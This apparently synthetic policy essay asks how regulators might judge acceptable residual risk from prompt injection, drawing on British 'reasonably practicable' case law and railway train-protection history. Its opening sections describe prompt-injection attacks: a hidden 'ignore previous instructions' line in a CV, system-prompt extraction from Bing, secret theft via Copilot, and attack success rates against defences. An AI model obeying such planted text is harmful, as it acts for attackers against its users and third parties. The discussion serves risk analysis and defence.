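# How regulators should judge acceptable residual risk from AI flaws that cannot be fixed

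## Why prompt injection cannot be closed, and what that asks of regulators

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants an instruction in text that an AI system should only be reading, and the system carries it out. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example from hiring. A recruiter asks a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to score whether candidates' CVs meet the firm's requirements. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model approves it, the candidate has manipulated the recruiter's software without using a password or breaking into the recruiter's computers.

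The Record's news report on the post, *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, treated the CV case as theoretical but said attackers had already used prompt injection to extract the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine and to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant.

David C wrote the post because many security professionals he spoke to took prompt injection for a new version of an older flaw, SQL injection. SQL is the language websites use to query their databases. A carelessly written site takes the text a visitor types into a form, inserts it into an SQL command and sends the result to the database. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change what the command does, and may obtain the entire database. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command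 with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database then treats that text only as a value, whatever it contains. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this fix depends on SQL having a grammar, which lets a parser, the component that breaks a command into its parts, tell code from data by rule.

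Such a rule cannot be applied inside a language model, because the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV enter the model as one run of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then predicts the most likely next token. Developers can put labels around the CV and add a warning that everything between them is only data, but the labels and the warning are also tokens, and they influence the prediction in the same way as the hidden line. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear, which is a large part of why the models are useful and why the attack is easy.

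An inspector can ask a firm whether its website uses parameterised queries, and a yes mostly settles whether the site is protected against SQL injection. SQL injection still took a long time to fade. Attackers were exploiting it in the 1990s, the attacks peaked around 2010, and Sony Pictures and LinkedIn were among the victims before better defaults made it rare. But throughout that period it was fairly easy to say what a careless site had left out. Nobody yet has a comparable yes-or-no question to ask a firm that uses a language model.

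David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than treating prompt injection as a coding error. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that an outsider with few permissions tricks into acting for him. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C argues that they cannot repair a language model in this respect, and that firms should work on making attacks rarer and less damaging. To estimate the possible damage, he suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can operate and asking what the worst outcome would be. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he concludes, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". He wrote that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate the flaw, but not that doing so is impossible.

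### What agencies and laboratories have said since

The laboratories that build the models largely agree with him. Two weeks after the NCSC's post, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about a browser agent, a program that views web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. The post compared prompt injection to scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic wrote when presenting results for its Opus 4.5 model that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune.

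National agencies then moved from describing the flaw to advising on which uses to avoid. In May 2026 six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which covers agents, AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. The agencies warned that agents inherit a vulnerability to prompt injection from the models inside them. For example, a phishing email could persuade an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They told organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to consider whether a simpler process would do the job with less risk. In a companion post, reprinted by New Business, the NCSC added that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if a firm cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

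At a London trade conference in June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that publishes widely used lists of software flaws, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). On 20 August the NCSC issued interim advice after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency warned firms not to rely solely on the safeguards inside a model, since attackers can bypass them, and promised formal guidance later. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* gives the Australian Signals Directorate's blunter verdict in its headline and reports that the agency prefers controls in the "harness", the ordinary software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools.

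Tests of Anthropic's Opus 5, a 2026 model, show a large improvement in resistance to prompt injection, but they do not show that the flaw is closed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on browser agents running the model succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the previous model. If real attackers did as well as Gray Swan's, about 20 of every 1,000 who made 15 attempts would get through. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a firm will meet, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attacks are not a random sample, because attackers look for methods the testers did not think of and repeat whatever works.

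Simon Willison, the programmer who named the attack in 2022, accepts that training has made models much harder to fool. But in June he advised against any live system in which one successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker will fail too (Willison, 2026). Published defences have kept failing against determined attackers. According to a September post by Willison (2026), one of these was a defence that Anthropic had recently made the default in its coding tool.

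### Three meanings of "cannot be fixed"

People who call prompt injection unfixable do not all mean the same thing, and the meanings call for different responses from a regulator.

Some people who say prompt injection cannot be closed mean that nobody could ever build an AI system without the flaw. Nobody has shown this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem, and does not settle whether a model could provably keep the two apart without becoming too expensive or much less capable. A related weakness does look permanent. The same paper notes that a model that never followed a planted instruction could still act on planted falsehoods. For example, a job candidate can invent a degree, and a forged invoice can carry a fraudster's account number. Anyone who acts on what strangers write runs this risk, including human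 clerks. If regulators approved only systems that could not be deceived, they would never approve one that acts on what strangers write, and the same standard would also close many offices staffed by people.

The evidence is much firmer for a narrower claim, that the flaw is impossible to remove from present models. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) contains a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data in the same way and has no enforced separation between them. The argument has three steps:

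1. The model converts all text, whoever wrote it, into the same kind of internal representation, so it cannot reliably recover where a given passage came from.
2. Attention, the mechanism by which each token affects the processing of others, lets untrusted text into the computation that determines what the model does next.
3. Training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endlessly many ways, so no amount of training can certify that the model will handle all of them alike.

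The proof rules out a guarantee, but it does not establish how often attacks succeed. A model that failed once in a billion attempts would be consistent with it. This matters because safety regulators spend most of their time on how often things fail and how badly, and seldom get guarantees. The result is also tied to a particular design. The paper compares prompt injection with buffer overflows, a flaw in which data spills over into the part of a computer's memory that controls the program. Engineers spent decades adding partial defences before buffer overflows were contained, mostly by programming languages that manage memory safely. A new model architecture might do the same for prompt injection. The *Lifecycle* survey describes success as a model that can take information from an untrusted document while nothing in the document can change its goals, its permissions or its rules for using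 tools. So a regulator who accepts in 2026 that a firm has done all it can should put a review date on the finding.

Others who say prompt injection cannbe fixed mean that a fix exists but would take away the function people wanted. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of hidden instructions in CV screening, describes work in which developers train a model for a single task until it loses the general ability to follow instructions. A model that can only score CVs is unlikely to obey a sentence ordering it to do something else. But it is no longer a general assistant, and a firm that rents a model over the internet often cannot retrain it. Another proposal is to reduce a model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant that opened a stranger's email would then have no more power than the stranger. The Record reported that the proposal's author conceded it would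 "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". It may not protect recruiters either, because a CV scorer has hardly any power except to set the score, which is what a cheating candidate wants to change.

"Unfixable" in this last sense means that a fix exists but is judged not worth the expense or the lost usefulness. The recruiter could always go back to having people read the CVs. When a firm tells a regulator that nobody can fix prompt injection, the regulator should find out whether the firm means that no safeguard exists or that it does not want to accept those losses. Engineers can say whether a safeguard exists, but whether the firm should have to use it is the kind of question safety law is meant to settle.

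### Who may go ahead

A provider is a firm that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. A deployer is a firm that uses the system in its own work or service, as the recruiter does with the CV scorer. In most cases, only the provider can redesign or retrain the underlying model. The deployer decides what the system reads, what it may do, who checks the output, and whether to use it at all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides the work similarly. It says developers still have defences to build against prompt injection, while deployers can isolate an agent, narrow its access and watch for odd behaviour.

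Providers have an interest in where that line falls. The Decoder objected that OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to spot a scam but only OpenAI can find a technical fix for its own product. The objection is fair for private users but weaker for a business that has read the NCSC's advice and still connects the model to its payment system. The NCSC's companion post holds people accountable for deciding to deploy an agent, the access they gave it, the safeguards around it and the consequences.

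None of this advice sets a standard for when a deployer has done enough. The risk that remains after all the chosen safeguards are in place is the residual risk, and David C told owners of such systems to expect some. The agencies advise keeping it low and, in the August version, keeping an agent's autonomy in proportion to the organisation's own risk tolerance. That works fairly well when the organisation bears the loss. But in the CV case, much of the loss falls on the honest candidate who would have had the interview, and the recruiter's risk tolerance is a poor guide to how much risk that candidate should have to accept.

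British safety law has a test for cases like this, where one party takes a risk that may harm others. That party must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means a firm must adopt every safeguard unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. The rule goes back to a 1949 judgment about the death of a coal miner. Because the test does not require zero risk, it is a natural candidate for a flaw that no one can remove. But Parliament and the courts developed it for workplaces and machinery, where the hazard is not an attacker looking for a way round the safeguards, and where an engineer can often estimate how much risk a given safeguard removes. The test also sets no upper limit on the risk that remains, so a firm might adopt every practicable safeguard and still be running a risk that no one should accept.

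Deployers can no longer plausibly claim not to know about prompt injection, and no product they can buy eliminates it. Regulators therefore have to decide when a company may knowingly deploy a system with this flaw, and what it must be able to show first.

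## A coal mine roof and the courts' meaning of "reasonably practicable"

The miner in the 1949 case, Edwards, was a timberman who put up supports in a colliery. He was walking along an unsupported underground roadway when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The rock contained a flaw, a "glassy slant", that nobody could have seen from the road. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines.

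Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. The side had fallen, so the road had not been secure, and Mrs Edwards did not need to prove carelessness. The Board could avoid liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the fall. *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case summary by the legal advice body CASCAIDr, describes the duty as absolute apart from that defence.

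The Board replied that the sides of the road had looked very strong and firm. It argued that if it had to support this road, it would have to support every road in every mine, which would cost too much. The Board lost. According to an encyclopedia article on the case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the deciding point was that the Board had to support only the roads that needed it. To know which roads those were, it would have had to assess them, and it had not. More than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports, yet according to CASCAIDr the Board's officials had never considered whether to support this one.

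Suppose a mine has ten miles of unsupported road, and one of those miles runs through broken rock. The cost of propping all ten miles does not justify leaving that one unsupported. A firm repeats the Board's mistake when it says it cannot afford to have someone check everything its AI agent does. Even if that is true, the firm still has to explain why nobody checks the payments the agent makes.

Lord Justice Asquith set out the test that British lawyers still quote. He said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should have. Two years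 earlier, the American judge Learned Hand had compared the cost of a precaution with the expected harm, but without this margin in favour of safety.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls *Edwards* the key case and says the courts have given little other guidance. It has since built a cost-benefit method on Asquith's comparison of risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it. It also tells its inspectors to assess risks location by location, because a safeguard that costs too much across a whole system may still be reasonably practicable at the most dangerous points.

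### A fault that nobody could find

Five years after *Edwards*, a very similar claim failed. Marl, a soft clay-rich rock, had fallen from the roof of a gypsum mine and killed a workman. The Court of Appeal in *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1952) and then the House of Lords, at that time the UK's highest court, in *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954) both ruled for the mine owner. The fall came from slickenside, a polished surface inside the rock along which a slab can slip, and nobody knew how to detect it before a fall. The company tested its roofs by tapping them and did not use props.

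The claimant argued that the company could have propped every roof, and that "reasonably practicable" meant no more than "practicable". Lord Justice Jenkins thought this went much too far, because an owner would have to prop even a roof that his engineers had advised was perfectly secure, which would be a pure waste of money. He held that an owner has to do what appears necessary and sufficient on the best assessment available just before the accident. In the House of Lords, Lord Reid gave several reasons why the company had not needed to use props. Lord Mance later summarised them in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). The danger was very rare. Propping would have involved considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense. Props would not have given anything like complete protection, and they might have made the miners feel safer than they were.

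Both flaws were hidden, yet the Coal Board lost and the Gotham company won. The Gotham company had a method of checking its roofs, and the judges could weigh propping against a danger they found to be very rare. The Board could show nothing comparable.

A planted instruction resembles slickenside in that no deployer can reliably find it before the model acts on it. Much of what Lord Reid said about props also applies to the filters that firms put in front of their models. Filters cost money, they miss some attacks, and staff who trust them may stop paying attention. His point about rarity does not apply, because attacks succeeded too often in the Gray Swan tests, even against one of the most resistant models. An attacker, unlike a fault in the rock, can also look for the part of a system that a firm has left unprotected. Lord Tucker, another judge in *Marshall*, said that a secure roof must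 be secure against all the known geological hazards of mining but need not withstand an earthquake or an atom bomb. Prompt injection is a known hazard of using language models in much the same sense.

So *Edwards* is the closer case for most current uses. *Marshall* could still help a firm that had weighed a particular filter and left it out because it caught very little. The false-security argument would need some evidence that staff do relax, and it would not help a firm that had never considered the matter.

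### Which risks count

Both mining cases were claims for compensation. Since the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, "reasonably practicable" has mostly mattered in prosecutions. Section 2 of the Act requires employers to ensure their employees' health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable, and section 3 requires them to protect other people from risks created by the business. Nobody can sue for breach of these duties, but a textbook chapter, *Reasonably practicable*, says that the older cases still shape how lawyers interpret them. The Act deals with injury and ill health, so a job candidate who lost an interview to a cheat could not rely on it unless Parliament extended the test to losses of that kind.

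Later courts had to decide whether an employer must guard against dangers it could not have expected. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v HM Inspector of Factories* (1990), a contractor's worker died in a flash fire while cleaning a paint-spraying booth at a car plant. The contractor's men had ignored several of Austin Rover's safety instructions. The House of Lords held that the company was not guilty, because it did not have to guard against misuse it had no reason to expect. Lord Goff said that the likelihood of the danger has to be weighed against the means of removing it, including the cost. Foreseeability therefore affects how large the risk on Asquith's scale was at the time.

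The Court of Appeal applied this to employees in *R v HTM Ltd* (2006). CMS's *R v HTM reasonable practicability examined*, a law firm's note, describes how two experienced men died in January 2002 when a mobile lighting tower they were moving at some roadworks touched an overhead electricity cable. The accepted practice was to lower the lights first. The court rejected the regulator's arguments that employers should take reasonable steps even against unforeseeable risks, and that the men's own negligence had no bearing on the company's guilt. LCCSA's *R v HTM LTD* (2006) explains that a company may bring evidence that it had taken all reasonable steps to make the accident unlikely, and the jury then decides. In this case the jury acquitted. The ruling was narrower than the account in Thomas (2006), *HSE loses appeal in unforseeable risks case*, which reported that employers cannot be found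 negligent when staff act outside their remit.

A deployer could rely on *HTM* if an employee had connected an agent to the payroll system against clear instructions, but it could hardly claim that a hostile email was unforeseeable when so many agencies have warned of that risk.

In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords considered how serious a danger must be before it counts as a risk. A worker named Riley had died when his dumper truck overturned and buried him in its load. Lord Hope said that the 1974 Act covers material risks, meaning those that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against. He said it leaves out trivial or fanciful risks and does not aim to create an environment that is "entirely risk free".

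This left some doubt about who had to address foreseeability, and when. Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* reports two appeals in which the prosecution argued that foreseeability was relevant only to the employer's defence. The Court of Appeal upheld both convictions but rejected that argument. It considered that foreseeability also helps to show whether there was a material risk, although prosecutors need not show that anyone could have foreseen the particular accident. That distinction would matter a good deal for prompt injection, because it is easy to foresee that some attack will succeed but impossible to foresee its wording.

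### Who has to prove it

Investigators never found out why Riley's truck overturned. But they found that he was not wearing a seat belt, and that nobody had trained him, given him a helmet or assessed the risks of the work, according to CMS's *R v Chargot*. The jury convicted two companies and a director, who had to pay a £75,000 fine and £100,000 in costs.

On appeal, the defendants argued that the prosecution should have to identify the specific things they had done wrong. The law lords unanimously disagreed. 9SJS's *Chargot Limited*, a summary of the case, explains that the 1974 Act imposes a duty to achieve a result. If an employee is injured at work, the employer has on the face of it failed to achieve it. Under section 40, the accused must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. It must show that this is more likely than not, which is the civil standard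 of proof. SHP Online, a safety trade magazine, noted that prosecutors may need more evidence to show that there was a risk if nobody has yet been harmed.

The same rule would suit AI cases, because often nobody can say why a model followed one planted instruction after ignoring a hundred others. If the regulator had to explain that before acting, it could seldom act. Under the *Chargot* approach, the regulator would show that the deployment exposed people to a material risk, and the deployer would then have to explain why it had done no more. The deployer is also the party with the logs, access settings and test results.

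Reversing the burden of proof in a criminal trial is a serious step, since the accused normally has the benefit of the doubt. Lord Hope accepted the reversal in section 40. But the legal blog post *Don't mention rights* (2008) quotes him relying on an earlier ruling that courts must judge each such provision in its particular circumstances, not by a rule of thumb. A new AI offence with a reversed burden would need its own justification, which would be harder to find if individuals could be imprisoned for it.

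In civil claims under the older factory and mining laws, the burden of proof also lay on the employer. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that a reasonable precaution was available. Lord Dyson doubted in *Baker* that this difference would decide many cases, but it mattered in *Edwards*, where the Board lost largely because it had no evidence that it had weighed anything.

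### How gross the disproportion must be

Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire. From 1971 to 1989 she was exposed to noise of about 85 decibels, which slightly damaged her hearing. An official code of practice from 1972 set a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day, with a warning that this would not protect everyone. A 1982 internal memorandum at Pretty Polly, another knitting firm, gave the risk of hearing damage after 40 years as 10% at 85 decibels and 21% at 90. The trial judge found that neither cost nor difficulty would have justified employers in offering no ear protection against noise below the limit.

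The Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith held that an employer who has identified any risk must remove it unless the cost and difficulty of doing so substantially outweigh the risk. She did not see how an official body's view that a risk was "acceptable" could be relevant. Mrs Baker won on that reading. The UK Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2011 by three votes to two. The majority held that a workplace is "safe" if it is safe by the knowledge and standards of its time, and that the 1972 code had set those standards until the late 1980s. An average employer who followed the code was not in breach before 1990. Pretty Polly and the textile group Courtaulds had understood the risk by 1983, so they were potentially liable from 1985.

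This gives official guidance great weight, so regulators should be careful what they publish. If an agency announced that it would tolerate a 2% attack success rate for email agents, firms would probably have a defence up to that rate, even if a cheap safeguard would have lowered it. Lord Dyson accepted that a code may not protect an employer if heavy lobbying has weakened it or if it has fallen behind the science. The science of prompt injection changes within months. A laboratory that knew from its own tests that the official figure was too generous would be in the same position as Courtaulds.

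Lord Mance also criticised Smith's view that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before an employer may refuse a precaution. He called this "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which only requires the employer to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. If even "substantial" adds too much to the words of the statute, then "gross" must too. *Factory fit*, an article in the lawyers' magazine Solicitors Journal, accordingly said that the disproportion "need not be gross".

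That puts it too strongly. The majority had already decided the case on the meaning of "safe", so they did not need to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant, and Lord Mance himself said that the point did not strictly arise. Lawyers call such a remark *obiter*: later courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. It did not have clear majority support either, as the five opinions in the UK Supreme Court show:

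| Judge | Position on disproportion |
|---|---|
| Lord Mance | Rejected "substantial disproportion" as a gloss |
| Lord Dyson | Adopted the two paragraphs before the remark, but not the remark |
| Lord Saville | Agreed in general terms with both Lord Mance and Lord Dyson |
| Lord Kerr (dissenting) | Required a gross disproportion, citing *Edwards* |
| Lord Clarke (dissenting) | Relied on the passage in which Lord Kerr did so |

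No later court has overruled *Edwards*, and HSE still tells its inspectors that a duty-holder (the firm that owes the duty) may refuse a safeguard only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Lord Mance had a point about the wording, because Parliament wrote "reasonably practicable" and the judges added the margin. In *Marshall*, Lord Keith had already rejected the proportion between risk and sacrifice as the only measure of an employer's duty. A legislature that wants AI firms to spend more on a safeguard than the harm it prevents would cost should therefore say so in the statute. Disputes over nuclear power have led the British government to plan a statutory definition of gross disproportion.

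### A challenge from Brussels and a list from Australia

While the UK was still a member of the European Union, the European Commission tried to have the phrase struck down. A 1989 directive made employers responsible for protecting their workers "in every aspect related to the work". It let member states limit that responsibility only for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond employers' control, or for exceptional events that no amount of care could have avoided. The directive did not mention cost, so the Commission saw "so far as is reasonably practicable" as an escape clause, since a British employer could avoid responsibility for a foreseeable accident by proving that preventing it would have cost too much.

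The European Court of Justice dismissed the action in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05) in June 2007. It held that the directive required employers to provide safety but did not make them liable regardless of fault, and that the exceptions for extraordinary events did not imply such liability. The Commission could still have won by showing that the British phrase weakened the duty itself. The Court found that the Commission had not shown this, partly because it had not explained clearly enough what the duty required other than liability without fault. Casemine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*, a case summary, takes the ruling to show that the British standard complies with EU law. A safer reading is that the Commission failed to prove that it does not. The Court never said that money may be weighed against safety in the way Asquith described.

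Australian legislators kept the test and wrote out what goes into it. Every state and territory except Victoria has adopted the model Work Health and Safety Act of 2011. Section 18 of that Act defines "reasonably practicable" as what a person could reasonably have done at the time, after weighing all relevant matters, including:

1. how likely the hazard or risk is to occur;
2. how much harm it might do;
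3. what the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and about ways of removing or reducing it;
4. whether those ways are available and suitable;
5. after all of these, what they cost, including whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk".

This list covers most of the British case law. Foreseeability comes under the third item, and Lord Reid's doubts about props that protect only partly would come under the fourth, which includes whether a safeguard is suitable. Lord Mance's objection would have no force in Australia, because legislators there wrote "grossly disproportionate" into the law. Cost comes last, though an Australian court may still find that it outweighs the rest. But a firm has to assess the risk and find out what safeguards exist before it considers their cost, so it cannot start from its budget and choose a level of risk to fit.

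This order would also be useful in an AI rule because the third item makes a firm responsible for what it ought to know about ways of reducing the risk. A deployer could not defend itself by saying that its supplier had never mentioned an approval step or a narrower set of permissions.

### When no safeguard removes the hazard

A firm cannot satisfy the test by proving that a complete fix is impossible. In a 1968 factory case, Lord Upjohn said that the occupier must make the workplace "100 per cent safe" by a reasonable standard of care if that is reasonably practicable. If it is not, the occupier must still make it as safe as is reasonably practicable, "to a lower percentage". Lord Mance quoted this passage in the UK Supreme Court. Section 17 of the Australian Act likewise requires a person to eliminate a risk so far as is reasonably practicable and, where that cannot be done, to minimise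 it to the same standard.

For prompt injection, a deployer would spend almost all its effort on that second step. It would have to consider each partial safeguard, such as read-only access, a filter or a human who approves payments, and either adopt it or show that the sacrifice involved is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. HSE adds that where several options pass the test, the firm must choose the option or combination with the lowest residual risk, even if another is much cheaper and reduces the risk almost as much. Lost output counts as part of the sacrifice, so the firm may include the hours its staff spend approving payments. It may not use a shortage of money as a reason to do less, because the standard is the same for rich and poor firms.

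The firm might also have to consider doing the job without the AI system. HSE accepts that it could not reject a dangerous design if the essence of the business depended on it, and could then only ask how far the firm could reduce the design's risks. But it expects such cases to be rare, because most businesses can achieve their purpose in more than one way. A company that sells a browser agent could argue that reading untrusted web pages is the essence of its product. The recruiter's business, however, is finding suitable candidates, which recruiters long did by reading CVs. If the test applied to the recruiter's software, the recruiter would have to show that the cost of going back to human readers, at least for the final decision, would be grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented.

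## Train protection on British railways and the price of a safeguard

Asquith told mine owners to weigh risk against sacrifice but gave them no units. In the 1990s Britain's railways had to express both in pounds because drivers sometimes passed red signals, a hazard the railways could reduce but not remove. Railway staff call this a signal passed at danger, or SPAD. Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems*, an account of the later public inquiry into the problem, reports 771 SPADs in 1994/95 and 596 in 1999/2000. Few did any harm, and SPADs caused a fatal accident less than once every two years, but one accident could kill dozens of people.

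Most trains already had the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounds a warning as the train approaches a red signal and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. A driver who cancels the warning can still pass the signal. Automatic Train Protection (ATP) monitors the train's speed and applies the brakes if necessary, whatever the driver does.

### Refused on cost

In December 1988 a crash at Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people. Anthony Hidden's official report recommended ATP for the whole network, after pilot schemes on the Great Western and Chiltern lines. *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, a later history, points out that ATP would not have prevented the Clapham crash.

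British Rail ran the pilots and reported on their costs and benefits. In March 1995 the Transport Secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that British Rail and Railtrack, the new owner of the track and signals, had advised against fitting ATP everywhere because "the costs far outweigh the benefits". In his written answer (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 March 1995 vol 257 cc781-3W*, 1995), he said that the accidents ATP would prevent accounted for about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, agreed with the advice and thought other safety spending would save more lives. Mawhinney gave no cost per death avoided, leaving the calculations to British Rail's report in the House library.

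He left open the use of ATP on some lines. The Commission wanted it as standard on new high-speed lines, and asked HSE and Railtrack to look for other parts of the network where it would be worth the money. This avoided the Coal Board's mistake in *Edwards* of using the cost of propping every road as the reason not to examine individual roads.

### How HSE does the sum

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns Asquith's comparison into a formula. A firm may refuse a safeguard if:

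sacrifice ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The benefit is the value in pounds of the deaths, injuries and illness that the safeguard would prevent. The disproportion factor is the highest ratio of cost to benefit at which the firm must adopt the safeguard. With a factor of 1, a firm could refuse any safeguard that cost more than the value of the harm it prevented.

The checklist works through the example of a chemical plant with a 25-year life and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion. The explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. HSE multiplies each number by an official value, by the yearly chance and by 25 years:

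| Harm | People | Value per person | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. That sum is small only because the explosion, which could kill 20 people, is so improbable. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the limit would be about £930,000.

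These values are in 2003 prices. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives a current figure of £2,012,000 for a fatal workplace accident, in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial loss. The figure covers only the cost to individuals, not the additional costs to employers and the government.

HSE's guidance mentions some rules of thumb for the disproportion factor, but HSE has no fixed scale. It told the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that a factor of up to 3 would apply to risks to workers. For the public, it suggested 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. HSE's nuclear inspectors took these figures as their starting point, and its major-hazards inspectors used similar ones. The factor should rise with the risk, and a firm has to justify the one it picks.

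A firm also has to check whether its conclusion would hold if its estimates were wrong. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Suppose a firm may refuse a safeguard only if the cost is more than 10 times the benefit, and it refuses one because it calculates a ratio of 20. If accidents are really three times as likely as the firm assumed, the ratio falls below 7 and the firm should have adopted the safeguard. A deployer's estimate of how often prompt injection will succeed could easily be wrong by more than a factor of three, so the deployer would need a very wide margin to refuse a safeguard on cost. Even a careful calculation cannot justify a risk above the tolerability limits, the levels that HSE regards as unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing them.

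### A cheaper system and two more crashes

After giving up on fitting ATP everywhere, the railway developed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which uses two pairs of radio loops on the track. The first pair, some way before the signal, times the train and triggers the brakes if it is approaching a red too fast. The second pair, at the signal, stops any train that passes a red. Dyer reports that the basic system could stop a train travelling at 74 mph within the standard 200 yards beyond the signal, if the train had good enough brakes. But about a third of the network's mileage allowed speeds above 75 mph. The equipment could also fail without the driver knowing.

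Railtrack estimated that the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) would prevent around 65% of accidents caused by signals passed at danger, at around 20% of the cost of Automatic Train Protection (ATP). Under the Health and Safety Executive's rule on choosing between options, that saving would not by itself have justified choosing TPWS over ATP. The Railway Safety Regulations 1999 also put the safer option first, requiring ATP where it was reasonably practicable and TPWS otherwise, as a minister explained in Hansard's *HC Deb 07 May 2002 vol 385 cc26-7W* (2002).

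A cheap safeguard can make a better one harder to justify later. Suppose Automatic Train Protection (ATP) costs £100 million and would prevent 100 accidents, while the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) costs £20 million and would prevent 65. Once the railway has TPWS, spending £100 million on ATP prevents only another 35 accidents, at nearly £3 million each instead of £1 million. Passenger groups feared that TPWS would give companies this reason to delay full protection. The Health and Safety Executive tells its inspectors to compare every option with the present situation, but this helps only if the firm considers all the options before it buys one. An AI deployer that installed a filter and later called narrower permissions disproportionate should therefore have to show that it considered both before installing the filter.

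At Southall in September 1997, a high-speed train passed a red signal, and seven people died in the resulting collision. The train had ATP on board as part of the pilot scheme, but the system was not in use. The AWS was also off, because of a fault that had been reported but not corrected. ATP would have prevented the crash, but TPWS would not have. At Ladbroke Grove in October 1999, a few months after ministers signed the TPWS regulations, a Thames Trains service passed a red signal and collided with a Great Western express, killing 31 people. TPWS would have prevented that collision.

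The Southall crash shows a weakness in any calculation of this kind, because a safeguard has no benefit when it is switched off. A firm that counts a human approval step as a safeguard should be able to show from its logs that somebody reads what the agent proposes.

### Why the government went beyond the sums

Professor John Uff and Lord Cullen, who had led the inquiries into the two crashes, published the report of their joint inquiry into train protection in March 2001. By then the estimated cost of TPWS had passed £450 million. HSE had assessed the regulations using a value of £2.65 million for each death prevented. At that value, and with no disproportion factor, spending £450 million is justified only if it prevents about 170 deaths, more than four times the number killed at Southall and Ladbroke Grove combined. With a factor of 10 the number falls to 17, and preventing one crash like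 Ladbroke Grove would be enough. This rough calculation leaves out injuries, damage and changes in prices, but it shows how much the result can depend on the factor.

The inquiry supported TPWS as a stopgap, although it had considerable doubts about how well it would work. It also recommended regulations requiring that by 2010 the European Train Control System, a newer form of ATP, protect all trains running at over 100 mph. According to Dyer, the inquiry accepted that any future ATP system would cost many times more than a cost-benefit analysis could support, but found a general consensus in favour of having one.

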